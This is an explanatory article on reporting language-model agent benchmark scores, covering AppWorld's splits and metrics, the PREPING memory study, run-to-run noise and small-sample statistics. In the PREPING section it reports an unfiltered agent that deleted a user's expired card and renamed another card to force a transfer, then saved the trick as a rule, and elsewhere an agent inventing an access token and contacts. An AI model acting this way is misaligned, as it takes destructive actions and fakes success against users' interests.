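# Reporting Agent Benchmark Results: Few Runs, Split Averages, and Fair Comparison of Memory Methods

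## How an agent benchmark score is produced

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model act on other software. The program gives the model an instruction, the model replies with an action (usually a few lines of code), and the program executes the action and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a step limit. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. Each task consists of a starting situation, an instruction and an automatic checker, a small program that determines whether the agent succeeded. The usual score is the percentage of tasks the agent completes successfully.

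Papers use these percentages to argue that one way of building agents beats another, often by a few points. How much a few points mean depends on how many times the authors repeated the test, which tasks they used, what they averaged together, and what information each method had beforehand. A results table compresses or leaves out these details. A run is one complete pass of an agent over a set of test tasks. The same agent seldom gets exactly the same score twice, so papers commonly report an average over several runs, often three, with the spread after a ± sign. A split is a fixed subset of a benchmark's tasks used for one purpose, such as training or final testing.

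### One task from instruction to verdict

AppWorld, a benchmark that Harsh Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, simulates nine everyday apps: Amazon, Gmail, Spotify, Venmo (payments between friends), Splitwise (shared expenses), Todoist (to-do lists), SimpleNote, a phone and a file system. An agent operates them through 457 APIs, which are named operations such as "log in" or "search contacts". The purchases, messages and playlists of about 100 invented people are stored in 101 database tables with about 370,000 rows, according to *ProST* (2025). *Position* (2026) also lists two helper apps, one that provides API documentation and another, Supervisor, that stores the user's passwords, addresses and payment cards. The average task involves 1.8 apps and 9.5 APIs.

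*When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a record of an agent doing one such task. The instruction was "Email the birth certificate found in my file system to my husband." The agent first fetched the user's passwords and profile from Supervisor. It logged in to the file system, the phone and Gmail, searched the file system for names containing "birth", and found a PDF. It then searched the phone's contacts for the relationship "husband" and found one person with an email address. Finally, it prepared a message to that address with the PDF attached, sent it, and called the operation that marks a task as complete.

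The checker examines the state of the simulated world after the agent stops and gives no credit for those steps. *HyperAgent* (Zhai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that verify that the requested changes happened, that no unintended changes happened, and that the agent's final answer matches the reference answer where the task calls for one. For the birth certificate, such tests would look for a sent email to the right person with the right file. An agent that sent it but also deleted an old message should fail, while one that found the husband's address by some other route should still pass.

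In the published AppWorld scores, a task counts as solved only if every check passes, so a task that passes nine checks out of ten counts the same as one the agent never started. AppWorld can also report the fraction of checks that passed, and people who train models on it use that fraction. For example, *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it as the training reward.

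AppWorld also groups its tasks into scenarios. Each scenario is a template with three variants, which are worded similarly but differ in the simulated user or in some detail of the request. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows several agents on two variants of one scenario. In the first, the user wants to text those parents and siblings who have no Venmo account, telling them to get one. In the second, the recipients are siblings and roommates. An agent without special training failed both, and at one point it made up an access token and a list of contacts and used them. A second agent, which had learned from a stronger model's successful attempts, reached the sending step on both variants but still failed both. A third, after further training by trial and error, looked up who had a Venmo account before it sent anything,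 and passed both. Success on the variants of one scenario tends to depend on the same piece of understanding.

### Splits, TGC and SGC

AppWorld has 250 scenarios with three tasks each, for a total of 750 tasks in four splits. Most AppWorld users do not have all 750. Cheng and colleagues note that the AppWorld paper lists 105 training tasks while the public release they used has 90, and the development split (for tuning and choosing between versions of an agent) is also three tasks short.

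| Split | Scenarios in the paper | Tasks in the paper | Tasks in the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 35 | 105 | 90 |
| Dev | 20 | 60 | 57 |
| Test-Normal | 56 | 168 | 168 |
| Test-Challenge | 139 | 417 | 417 |

Other papers give slightly different totals. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) counts 90 training and 60 development tasks, 735 in all, and *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* drops two more development tasks because of bugs in their definitions. Every count agrees on the two test sets, so these differences matter little for reading a test score. They matter more for methods that learn from the training tasks, because those methods have about a seventh fewer training tasks than the original paper suggests.

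Test-Normal tasks resemble the training tasks. Test-Challenge tasks are harder, and each requires at least one app that never appears in training. According to Wang and colleagues, the unseen apps are Amazon and Gmail, so the birth-certificate task, which uses Gmail, should belong to Test-Challenge.

AppWorld papers report two percentages for each test set. Task Goal Completion (TGC) is the percentage of tasks for which every check passes. Scenario Goal Completion (SGC) is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent solves all three variants. SGC can never exceed TGC. An agent that solves two of the three variants in every scenario has a TGC of 66.7 and an SGC of zero. If it instead solved all three variants in two thirds of the scenarios and none in the rest, both figures would be about 66.7. SGC therefore measures whether an agent handles a kind of request reliably, but on a coarser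 scale. On Test-Normal, one task changes TGC by 0.6 points, while one scenario changes SGC by 1.8 points. On the larger Test-Challenge, the steps are 0.24 and 0.72 points.

Scores on this benchmark have risen sharply. Princeton University's *AppWorld Challenge* leaderboard lists a TGC of 30.2 and an SGC of 13.0 on Test-Challenge, from a single run, as the best result with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Cheng and colleagues report that OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 solved 91.1 percent of all 585 test tasks. Better models surely account for most of the difference, but the two results also cover different task sets and come from different set-ups. Cheng and colleagues gave their agents a prepared list of APIs for each task, which spared them much of the searching, and stopped every attempt after 30 turns. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* allowed 50 interactions at test time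 and reran an episode from scratch, up to five times, when the AppWorld server broke down. A score therefore depends on the prompt, step limit and retry rules as well as the model. Comparisons are safest within one table, where a single team has held those settings constant.

### Agent memory and the PREPING study

The model's weights normally stay fixed while an agent works, so what it learns in one task doesn't carry over to the next. For example, an agent may discover that an app's first page of search results is never the full list, then have to discover it again in the next task. With agent memory, the program adds text built from earlier experience to the agent's prompt. In the studies discussed here, this text is a "playbook", a list of short pieces of advice about the environment and its pitfalls.

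The methods fall into two groups, depending on where their experience comes from. Task-informed methods learn from tasks in the environment where the agent will work, either before deployment (offline) or as users' requests arrive (online). Pre-task methods use no such tasks. The agent may read the documentation and try out the software, but it has to guess what users will want.

The results table in *PREPING* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of its kind because it separates the two groups and gives a spread for every score. PREPING is a pre-task method in which the agent invents its own practice tasks. Three copies of the same language model play different roles, and the procedure keeps two separate texts: construction notes, which guide further practice, and the solver memory, which the agent will eventually use.

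1. The Proposer reads the API documentation and the construction notes and writes ten practice tasks. The notes record which apps practice has covered, which tasks failed and why, and what really exists in the environment. In one example they showed 27 uses of Amazon and four of Gmail, and the Proposer came up with a question about how many email threads in the inbox have attachments.
2. The Solver attempts each task in AppWorld, with whatever solver memory exists so far.
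3. The Validator reads the task and the record of the attempt and gives two scores from 1 to 5, one for whether the task was feasible at all and one for whether the Solver completed it. A request to add song number 555 to a playlist turned out to be infeasible, for instance, because there is no such song.
4. Every attempt, including the rejected ones, goes into the construction notes. Only attempts with a feasibility score of 5 may change the solver memory, and two further prompts boil those down to short pieces of advice.

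After ten rounds, which is 100 practice tasks, the memory is final, and the agent carries the same text into all 585 test tasks.

Without the filter in the last step, memory can lower an agent's score. Choi and colleagues describe an unfiltered version in which a practice task called for a transfer of $100 from Venmo to a Wells Fargo card that had expired. The agent deleted the card, renamed a MasterCard "Wells Fargo", and completed the transfer. The memory then gained a general rule recommending this trick. With unfiltered memory, the agent's TGC on Test-Normal was 47.8, against 69.6 with no memory. The Validator is itself a language model and makes mistakes, so the team had 12 people judge 100 attempts, with three people judging each. The human verdict agreed with the Validator on 92.3 percent of the tasks it accepted as feasible.

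The later method *DAEDALUS* (2026) also builds memory from tasks the agent sets itself, but it starts from a written survey of the environment. Its survey of AppWorld assigns 22 percent to Spotify and 18 percent to Todoist.

### The AppWorld results

Choi and colleagues compare seven methods, all using DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with extended reasoning turned off. Base has no memory. Direct Memory turns the documentation into a playbook without executing anything. Random Exploration lets the agent try out the apps without a goal. Guided Exploration does the same but shows the agent which APIs it has already visited, to encourage it to try new ones. PREPING is the fifth pre-task method. The two task-informed methods are versions of ACE (Agentic Context Engineering), an earlier technique for growing a playbook. ACE-Offline learns from the training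 tasks before the test. ACE-Online starts with an empty playbook and adds to it while working through the test tasks.

The team ran each experiment three times and reported the mean and standard deviation. For a memory method, each run includes building a new memory from scratch and testing the agent with it, so the standard deviation reflects differences between memories as well as differences between attempts at the same task. Base has no memory, so its runs consist of the test alone.

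| Method | Test-Normal TGC | Test-Normal SGC | Test-Challenge TGC | Test-Challenge SGC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pre-task* | | | | | |
| Base | 69.6 ± 1.7 | 49.4 ± 0.8 | 56.7 ± 0.9 | 36.7 ± 1.5 | 53.1 ± 0.9 |
| Direct Memory | 72.8 ± 3.3 | 55.4 ± 7.7 | 56.0 ± 4.9 | 34.5 ± 5.6 | 54.7 ± 5.1 |
| Random Exploration | 73.6 ± 3.3 | 52.4 ± 10.5 | 55.9 ± 3.1 | 36.9 ± 2.7 | 54.7 ± 3.8 |
| Guided Exploration | 74.6 ± 1.7 | 56.0 ± 3.7 | 56.6 ± 1.4 | 35.0 ± 3.4 | 55.6 ± 1.9 |
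| PREPING | 83.7 ± 0.3 | 70.2 ± 3.0 | 72.2 ± 1.3 | 54.7 ± 2.7 | 70.2 ± 1.7 |
| *Task-informed* | | | | | |
| ACE-Offline | 82.7 ± 0.8 | 69.1 ± 3.0 | 69.0 ± 1.4 | 50.3 ± 3.1 | 67.8 ± 0.6 |
| ACE-Online | 80.4 ± 2.7 | 65.5 ± 5.1 | 78.3 ± 1.2 | 60.9 ± 0.9 | 71.3 ± 2.0 |

The last column is the plain mean of the four before it.

### Standard deviation and standard error

The standard deviation describes how far individual runs typically land from their mean. If three runs score 70, 73 and 76, their mean is 73, and they differ from it by −3, 0 and +3. The squares of these differences add up to 18. Dividing by the number of runs minus one gives 9, and the square root of 9 gives a standard deviation of 3 points.

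The standard error estimates how far the mean is likely to be from the average of a very large number of runs. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 3/√3, or about 1.7 points. With twelve runs of the same variability, the standard error would fall to about 0.9 points. The standard deviation would not systematically shrink, because individual runs would vary as much as before. A reader who mistakes one for the other when interpreting a ± will misjudge the variability of a three-run result by a factor of 1.7. Neither number, computed this way, includes the uncertainty from having tested on these particular tasks.

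When computing a standard deviation, some software divides by the number of runs instead of that number minus one, which in the example would give 2.4 instead of 3. Papers rarely state which divisor they used, but here it can be worked out from the table. Test-Normal has 56 scenarios, so three runs make 168 attempts, and Base's mean SGC of 49.4 percent corresponds to 83 successes. The most even split of 83 across three runs is 27, 28 and 28, which gives scores of 48.2, 50.0 and 50.0. Dividing by two yields a standard deviation of 1.0, and dividing by three yields 0.8, the figure in the table. Any less even split would make both standard deviations larger. The ACE-Offline entry of 82.7 ± 0.8 for TGC also fits a divisor of three and cannot come from a divisor of two.

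The same presumably holds for the whole table. If so, the usual estimate of run-to-run variation is about 22 percent higher than each printed ± figure, and the standard error is the printed figure divided by √2, not √3. For PREPING's average of 70.2 ± 1.7, the standard error would be about 1.2 points.

### What Choi and colleagues conclude

Choi and colleagues' main claim is that useful memory can exist before the first task. On AppWorld, PREPING averages 17.1 points above Base and is the best pre-task method in every column. They also report gains over Base of 19.3 points on BFCL v3 and 5.4 on MCP-Universe, two other tool-use benchmarks. They argue that documentation alone and exploration without goals bring only limited gains. The three methods of that sort average between 1.6 and 2.5 points above Base on AppWorld. They attribute this to a lack of task-level objectives, which leaves exploration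 shallow and repetitive.

A second claim is that PREPING, which never saw a real task, "exceeds ACE-Offline and is close to ACE-Online" on AppWorld. Both ACE methods are task-informed. The margins are much smaller than those for the first claim. PREPING scores 2.4 points above ACE-Offline and 1.1 below ACE-Online, while the printed spreads for the three methods in that column range from 0.6 to 2.0.

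The paper also reports that the two approaches combine well. When ACE-Online starts from PREPING's memory instead of an empty playbook, its average rises from 71.3 to 76.3. The paper further argues that PREPING costs less because a finished memory needs no updating while users wait. On AppWorld, ACE-Online costs 2.99 times as much as PREPING per task during deployment, or 2.83 times as much overall when PREPING's practice is included.

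## Why the same agent scores differently each time

The reported spreads in the PREPING table range from 0.3 to 10.5 points, even though each method used the same model, instructions and tasks in every run. This variation is called run noise. It comes from random choices between words, rounding errors on the servers, changes in the environment and, for methods that use memory, differences in the text the agent wrote for itself beforehand. Most of these sources mainly affect tasks one at a time, so lucky successes tend to offset unlucky failures, but a new memory can shift many tasks at once.

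### Sampling and rounding

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it picks one. The temperature setting controls how random that pick is. At temperature 1 the program draws at random according to the model's probabilities, lower settings favour the likelier tokens, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the likeliest one. Choi and colleagues set the temperature to 0 when the agent solved tasks, 0.7 when it judged attempts and wrote memory, and 1.0 when it invented practice tasks. Sampling therefore added randomness while the agent built its memory, but not while it attempted the test tasks.

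Even at temperature 0, which in theory should produce the same text every time, the text often varies between runs, partly because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001.

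Rounding would give the same result every time if the server always added numbers in the same order. But a server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, drawing on work by the company Thinking Machines Lab. The agent's output can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the resulting shifts in token probabilities on several kinds of hardware. The shifts were negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where other tokens are plausible. Researchers who use a hosted model usually control neither the hardware nor the batch. Evaluation methods often don't account for this, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

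Engineers can fix this. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that gives identical results whatever the batch size but runs somewhat more slowly, and a scheme with less overhead that checks tokens and redoes them where necessary. Exact repeatability would bring the reported spread to zero, but it would not make the score more informative, because a trivial rewording of the prompt could still change what the agent does.

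*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, incidentally measured the noise at temperature 0. It compared an agent working alone with one that received feedback from a simulated user. The feedback came only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts in the two conditions were repeats of each other. On 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 percent), one first attempt passed and the other failed. With a different model, this happened on 104 of 820 tasks.

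If those 113 switches were independent, they would mostly cancel, typically leaving a net change of about 11 tasks (√113), or 1.1 points in the overall score. They were probably not all independent, because the tasks were grouped into projects of about 20. In the most extreme project, the first-attempt score fell from 30 percent to 0.

### The environment

The software an agent works in can also behave differently from one run to the next. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, by Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, lists slow responses, rate limits, unstable replies from outside services, and the rules for retries and timeouts as sources of variation. Their tests allowed 120 seconds per query and counted a timeout as a wrong answer, so a slow connection could make the agent fail a task.

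Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding-agent benchmark, between the set-ups with the most and the fewest resources. Those set-ups were fixed, but if the load on the machines varies between runs, the same effect adds noise to the scores. Infrastructure problems can also prevent some tasks from running at all. Epoch AI notes that such problems led OpenAI to evaluate two of its models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. AppWorld avoids much of this because its apps are simulated, although its server can still fail mid-task.

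### How one early difference spreads

An agent rereads everything it has written, and everything the software has returned, before it chooses its next action, so one different token changes the input to every later step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified. The same model was run twice at temperature 0 on a task to change how Django, a web framework, steps through the pages of a long list. The first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

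The two wordings mean almost the same thing, but the agents went on to run different commands. The agent that wrote "search" looked in only one file, whose location it had assumed. It later broke the file by inserting its new code in the wrong place, and failed the task. The agent that wrote "check" searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully, found the right place and passed.

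Such splits usually come early. For one of the models, the median position of the first difference between two runs was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0, so temperature 0 delayed the split but didn't prevent it. The runs typically split within the first 1 percent of the record. An early split doesn't necessarily change the result. In the *WatchPoint* comparison, almost nine tasks in ten ended with the same verdict both times.

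A small slip can also spread in office tasks like AppWorld's. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to register a client company in an accounting program and then bill it. The agent filled in the contact person's name as well as the company's, so the program created an individual customer instead of a company. The agent attached the invoices and a payment to that customer, saw the expected balance and moved on. The checker couldn't find the company and withheld 10 of the task's 33 points because of that one entry. All-or-nothing scoring magnifies such slips. If a task has 12 independent checks and the agent passes each with 95 percent probability, it passes all of them only 54 percent of the time.

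### Ten runs of twelve configurations

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured how much whole benchmark scores vary between runs. They combined three models with two agent programs (nano-agent, which they wrote, and R2E-Gym) and two temperatures (0 and the one recommended for each model), for twelve configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation over the ten runs.

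| Model and program | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym solved between 21.4 and 26.4 percent of the tasks at its recommended temperature. A team that ran it once before a change and once after could easily have measured a three-point improvement even if the change had no effect.

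Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairings, and in four of them the spread was larger. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so I would not conclude that temperature 0 makes agents noisier. It clearly doesn't make them deterministic, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by between 11 and 15 points.

These figures allow a rough estimate for AppWorld. If tasks vary independently, the noise in a benchmark score shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. The study's median standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would then correspond to about 2.6 points on the 168 tasks of Test-Normal and 1.6 on the 417 of Test-Challenge. PREPING reports somewhat smaller TGC spreads for its no-memory agent, 1.7 and 0.9 points.

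### How much the configuration explains

Researchers can also judge the noise by comparing it with the differences they want to measure. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. They varied how much the agent knew about the task, whether it reasoned in writing, how firmly the prompt asked it to check its work, its time limit and the size of its model. Each of the 432 resulting configurations attempted every task five times. In 42 percent of the task-configuration pairs, the agent finished in some runs but not in others.

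Among genuine attempts, the choice of configuration explained 46.1 percent of the variance in scores (the average squared distance from the mean), and differences between runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9 percent. When the team included completed runs that had made no progress, the configuration's share fell to 39.4 percent. The team concluded that comparing configurations takes about five runs of each.

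These shares do not carry over directly to AppWorld. Each score in the study came from a single task, whereas an AppWorld score is averaged over hundreds of tasks, which removes much of the noise. On the other hand, the study's configurations ranged from no extra information to a full recipe for the task, so the choice between two memory methods a few points apart would explain far less of the variation in scores.

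Mustahsan and colleagues also use the intraclass correlation, the statistic behind the 46.1 percent, but theirs measures how much of the variance came from some questions being harder than others. They asked the same questions 64 times. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and web searches, that share was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5. Readers should check whether an intraclass correlation describes differences between agents or between tasks.

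### A new memory for every run

Methods that build a memory add noise before the test begins. In PREPING, random sampling at temperature 1.0 determines which practice tasks the agent attempts, and the results influence every later round. Two memory builds that start identically can therefore produce different playbooks. One might warn that search results come in pages, while the other doesn't. The agent uses the same playbook for every test task, so a missing warning could make it fail a whole group of tasks, with no matching gain elsewhere to offset the loss.

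A simple model separates this construction noise from the rest:

run score = method mean + effect of the memory built + evaluation noise

The method mean is the average score over all the memories the method could produce. The memory effect is the distance between that average and the long-run score of the agent with this particular memory. Evaluation noise is whatever still changes when the agent repeats the test with the same memory. Statisticians call such a model nested, because each evaluation belongs to one memory. If a team builds B memories and tests each R times, the squared standard error of its average is

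construction variance / B + evaluation variance / (B × R)

Running more evaluations reduces only the evaluation noise. Suppose, for illustration, that construction noise has a standard deviation of 4 points and evaluation noise has a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Design | Typical spread between scores | Standard error a reader would calculate | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One memory, tested 3 times | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
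| One memory, tested 30 times | 2.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Three memories, tested once each | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Testing one frozen memory 30 times measures that memory's score very precisely but tells us almost nothing more about the method. The small ± would mislead anyone who took it to describe the method's performance. Frozen tests are the right choice for evaluating one finished playbook, such as one a company is about to deploy.

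Choi and colleagues used the design in the last row, so their standard deviations mix the two kinds of noise. To separate them, they would have to test each memory at least twice. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) does something similar for agents trained by trial and error, separating the noise from training runs, test maps and repeated evaluations. Its method comes from generalizability theory, which researchers have long used to study exam scores and ratings. Each source of noise needs its own remedy, and adding more repetitions of the wrong kind doesn't help.

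### Signs of construction noise in the PREPING results

On Test-Normal SGC, the reported standard deviation is 0.8 points for the baseline agent without memory, 7.7 for Direct Memory and 10.5 for Random Exploration. All the other memory methods range from 3.0 to 5.1. Construction noise would produce this pattern, but the baseline's low figure exaggerates the contrast. It is the smallest standard deviation possible for the baseline's mean score, and is surely due in part to luck.

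A better comparison is with the most noise that independent attempts could produce. If each task has its own fixed chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of a run's score is at most √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average success rate and n is the number of tasks. For SGC, n is the 56 scenarios, so the limit is 6.7 points for Random Exploration and 6.6 for Direct Memory. Both reported standard deviations are higher, but an estimate from three runs can exceed the true value by chance, and the excess for Direct Memory is small.

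In a side experiment, Choi and colleagues made the AppWorld documentation 66 percent longer by adding irrelevant pages from another benchmark, then had PREPING build its memory from it. The mean TGC on Test-Normal fell from 83.7 to 78.8, and the standard deviation rose from 0.3 to 7.3. If attempts were independent, the standard deviation here would be at most 3.2 points, and even at that maximum, three runs would show a spread as wide as 7.3 at most about once in 200 tries. Two runs at 84 and one at 68.5 would fit the published numbers, as would scores of roughly 70, 79 and 88. Either way, at least one run probably scored close to the 69.6 of an agent with no memory.

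So something shifted many tasks together, and the memory is the most likely cause, though a change at the company hosting the model could also affect a whole run. Scores don't always vary widely with memory. With the normal documentation, PREPING's TGC varied less than that of the agent without memory.

Evidence from other memory systems is mixed. *SubtleMemory* (2026) reran its whole procedure, including building the memory, for six systems that answer questions about a user's past. Scores changed by 0.85 points on average and 1.59 at most, but the test covered only two user histories. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) repeated its evaluation 11 times. The standard deviation was 1.6 points for the share of facts stored correctly and 2.9 points for the share of questions answered correctly, which suggests that much of the noise arose after storage.

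The spread was wider in *PAST-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that revise their own memory. Over three runs, the overall scores of two agents had standard deviations of 4 and 6 points on a 100-point scale, and the standard deviation in single categories reached 9. For methods that learn during the test, the order of the tasks also adds variation. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) estimates this at 1.8 points on one benchmark, compared with 1.1 for sampling. I think runs differ less when an agent records facts from a conversation than when it writes general advice from practice it chose itself, but none of these studies tests that directly.

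### Consistency task by task

A standard deviation gives no hint of whether an agent solves the same tasks each time, because successes and failures can trade places while the total stays put. Two other measures fill this gap. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If an agent attempts each task m times and succeeds c times, the estimates are

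pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(m, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 1, both formulas reduce to the ordinary average score.

Two agents each attempt three tasks four times. Agent A solves one task every time, one twice and one never. Agent B solves every task twice. Four runs form six pairs. For a task with two successes, one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 5/6, and one pair contains two successes, so pass^2 is 1/6.

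| Agent | Successes per task | Average score | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, 0 | 50.0 | 61.1 | 38.9 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 16.7 |

The averages are identical, but a user could rely on agent A for at least one kind of task. Agent B would be more useful to someone who can check the results and try again.

Real agents fall between the two. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym averaged 34.4 percent, with a pass@5 of 52.9 and a pass^5 of 15.5. If every task had been equally hard, pass^5 would have been only 0.5 percent (0.344 to the fifth power), so the agent solves some tasks dependably. Devstral-2 with nano-agent looked steadier, with an average of 63.5, a pass@5 of 76.2 and a pass^5 of 49.1. Yet with R2E-Gym at temperature 0, the same model gained 24.9 points from five attempts, the largest gain in the study. Consistency evidently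 depends on the program as well as the model. Researchers at Princeton University also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

For AppWorld, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, introduced Reliable Task Goal Completion (RTGC), the percentage of tasks that the agent solves in multiple runs. If that means all m runs, then RTGC is pass^k with k equal to m:

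RTGC = 100 × (tasks with c = m) / (all tasks)

The paper does not state how many runs it used, so its values are hard to compare with anyone else's, but they are still informative within the paper. On Test-Normal, a GPT-4o agent without worked examples had a TGC of 35.1 and an RTGC of 22.0. With two well-chosen examples in its prompt, it reached 65.8 and 61.3. The examples raised the number of tasks solved and narrowed the gap between solving a task once and solving it repeatedly from 13.1 points to 4.5. SGC, which reflects consistency across variants rather than across runs, also rose from 15.2 to 53.6.

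An author who reports pass^k or RTGC for a memory method also has to say whether the runs shared a memory. If three runs share one frozen playbook, pass^3 measures how reliably an agent using that playbook solves each task, but if each run builds its own, pass^3 measures how reliably the method solves each task across the playbooks it produces. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports these measures for its no-memory agent, whose attempts are independent, and treats variation between self-improving runs separately. The no-memory agent averaged 54.8 percent over three attempts at each of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, with a pass@3 of 65.4 percent and a pass^3 of 43.3 percent. Even without memory, then, the agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about 180 tasks.

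## What a mean and standard deviation over three runs can show

Three runs are enough to expose some lucky results. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) compared two agent configurations on a handful of coding tasks. In a single run, one configuration led by 0.054, and a lead of 0.300 on one task accounted for all of it. Jarmak then ran each configuration three times. The lead on that task disappeared, and the overall lead fell to 0.0035, too little to distinguish from zero. Jarmak calls three repeats a workable minimum but warns that the resulting noise estimate may be unstable.

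A standard deviation from three runs is a very rough estimate, so the plausible range around a three-run mean is much wider than the printed ±. This matters when readers use the ± to decide whether one method beats another.

### The interval around a three-run mean

Readers want to know a method's long-run average, which is its mean score over a very large number of runs. If run scores are normally distributed around that average with a true standard deviation σ, the mean of n runs falls within 1.96σ/√n of the long-run average 95 percent of the time.

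But nobody knows σ. Researchers have only s, the standard deviation of the few runs they made, and s is sometimes far too small. The ratio

t = (mean − long-run average) / (s/√n)

therefore takes extreme values more often than a normal distribution would allow. It follows Student's t distribution, whose width depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of independent deviations behind s. Three deviations from their own mean always add up to zero, so the first two determine the third, which leaves two degrees of freedom. With two, t lies between −4.303 and 4.303 in 95 percent of cases. The 95 percent interval for the long-run average is then

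mean ± 4.303 × s/√3, or about mean ± 2.5 s

For the earlier example of runs scoring 70, 73 and 76, the 95 percent interval is 65.5 to 80.5, which is two and a half times as wide as the range of the scores. The "95 percent" describes the procedure. If many teams each made three runs and calculated an interval this way, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the long-run average.

| Runs | 95% interval for the mean | 95% range for the true standard deviation | Chance that s is less than half the true value |
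|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.48 s | 0.52 s to 6.3 s | 22% |
| 5 | ± 1.24 s | 0.60 s to 2.9 s | 9% |
| 10 | ± 0.72 s | 0.69 s to 1.8 s | 1% |
| 20 | ± 0.47 s | 0.76 s to 1.5 s | under 0.1% |

Increasing the number of runs from three to five halves the width of the confidence interval for the mean. Most of that reduction comes from a better estimate of how much scores vary between runs, and the rest comes from averaging more scores.

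Some papers print the standard error after the ± instead. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, the mean plus or minus one standard error is a 68 percent confidence interval with large samples, but only a 58 percent one with three observations. By the same calculation, the mean plus or minus s is a 77 percent confidence interval with three observations.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative that assumes no particular distribution, gives intervals that are too narrow with three runs. It draws new samples from the observed scores, with replacement, and measures how much their means vary. With three runs there are 27 equally likely samples. One contains only the lowest score and another only the highest, so each has a probability of 3.7 percent. A nominal 95 percent interval cuts off 2.5 percent at each end, so it stretches from the worst run to the best. If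 scores are symmetric around the long-run average, all three runs fall on the same side of it one time in four, so the interval misses that average 25 percent of the time instead of 5. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, advise against using a bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

### What three runs reveal about the noise

The range for the true standard deviation is easy to derive when n is 3. For normally distributed scores, the chance that s comes out below a multiple c of the true value is

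1 − e^(−c²)

With three runs, the measured standard deviation s has a 22 percent chance of being less than half the true value σ and a 63 percent chance of being less than σ, so it is more often too low than too high. In 95 percent of cases, s lies between 0.16σ and 1.92σ, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for σ of 0.52s to 6.3s. A team that measures a standard deviation of 1 point can therefore rule out a true value of 10 points, but not 5.

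On MCP-Universe, Choi and colleagues report a standard deviation of zero for Guided Exploration in two categories, with scores of 12.1 ± 0.0 on repository tasks and 31.3 ± 0.0 on browser tasks. The scores in those two columns fit test sets of 33 and 32 tasks, so the agent must have solved exactly four repository tasks and ten browser tasks in every run, though not necessarily the same ones each time. If the count typically varies by one task from run to run, three runs tie about once in twelve tries. The MCP-Universe table contains 24 scores for single categories, so two ties are about what noisy agents would produce. Putting 0.0 into the interval formula would give an interval of zero width, which would wrongly imply certainty about a method after three runs on 33 tasks.

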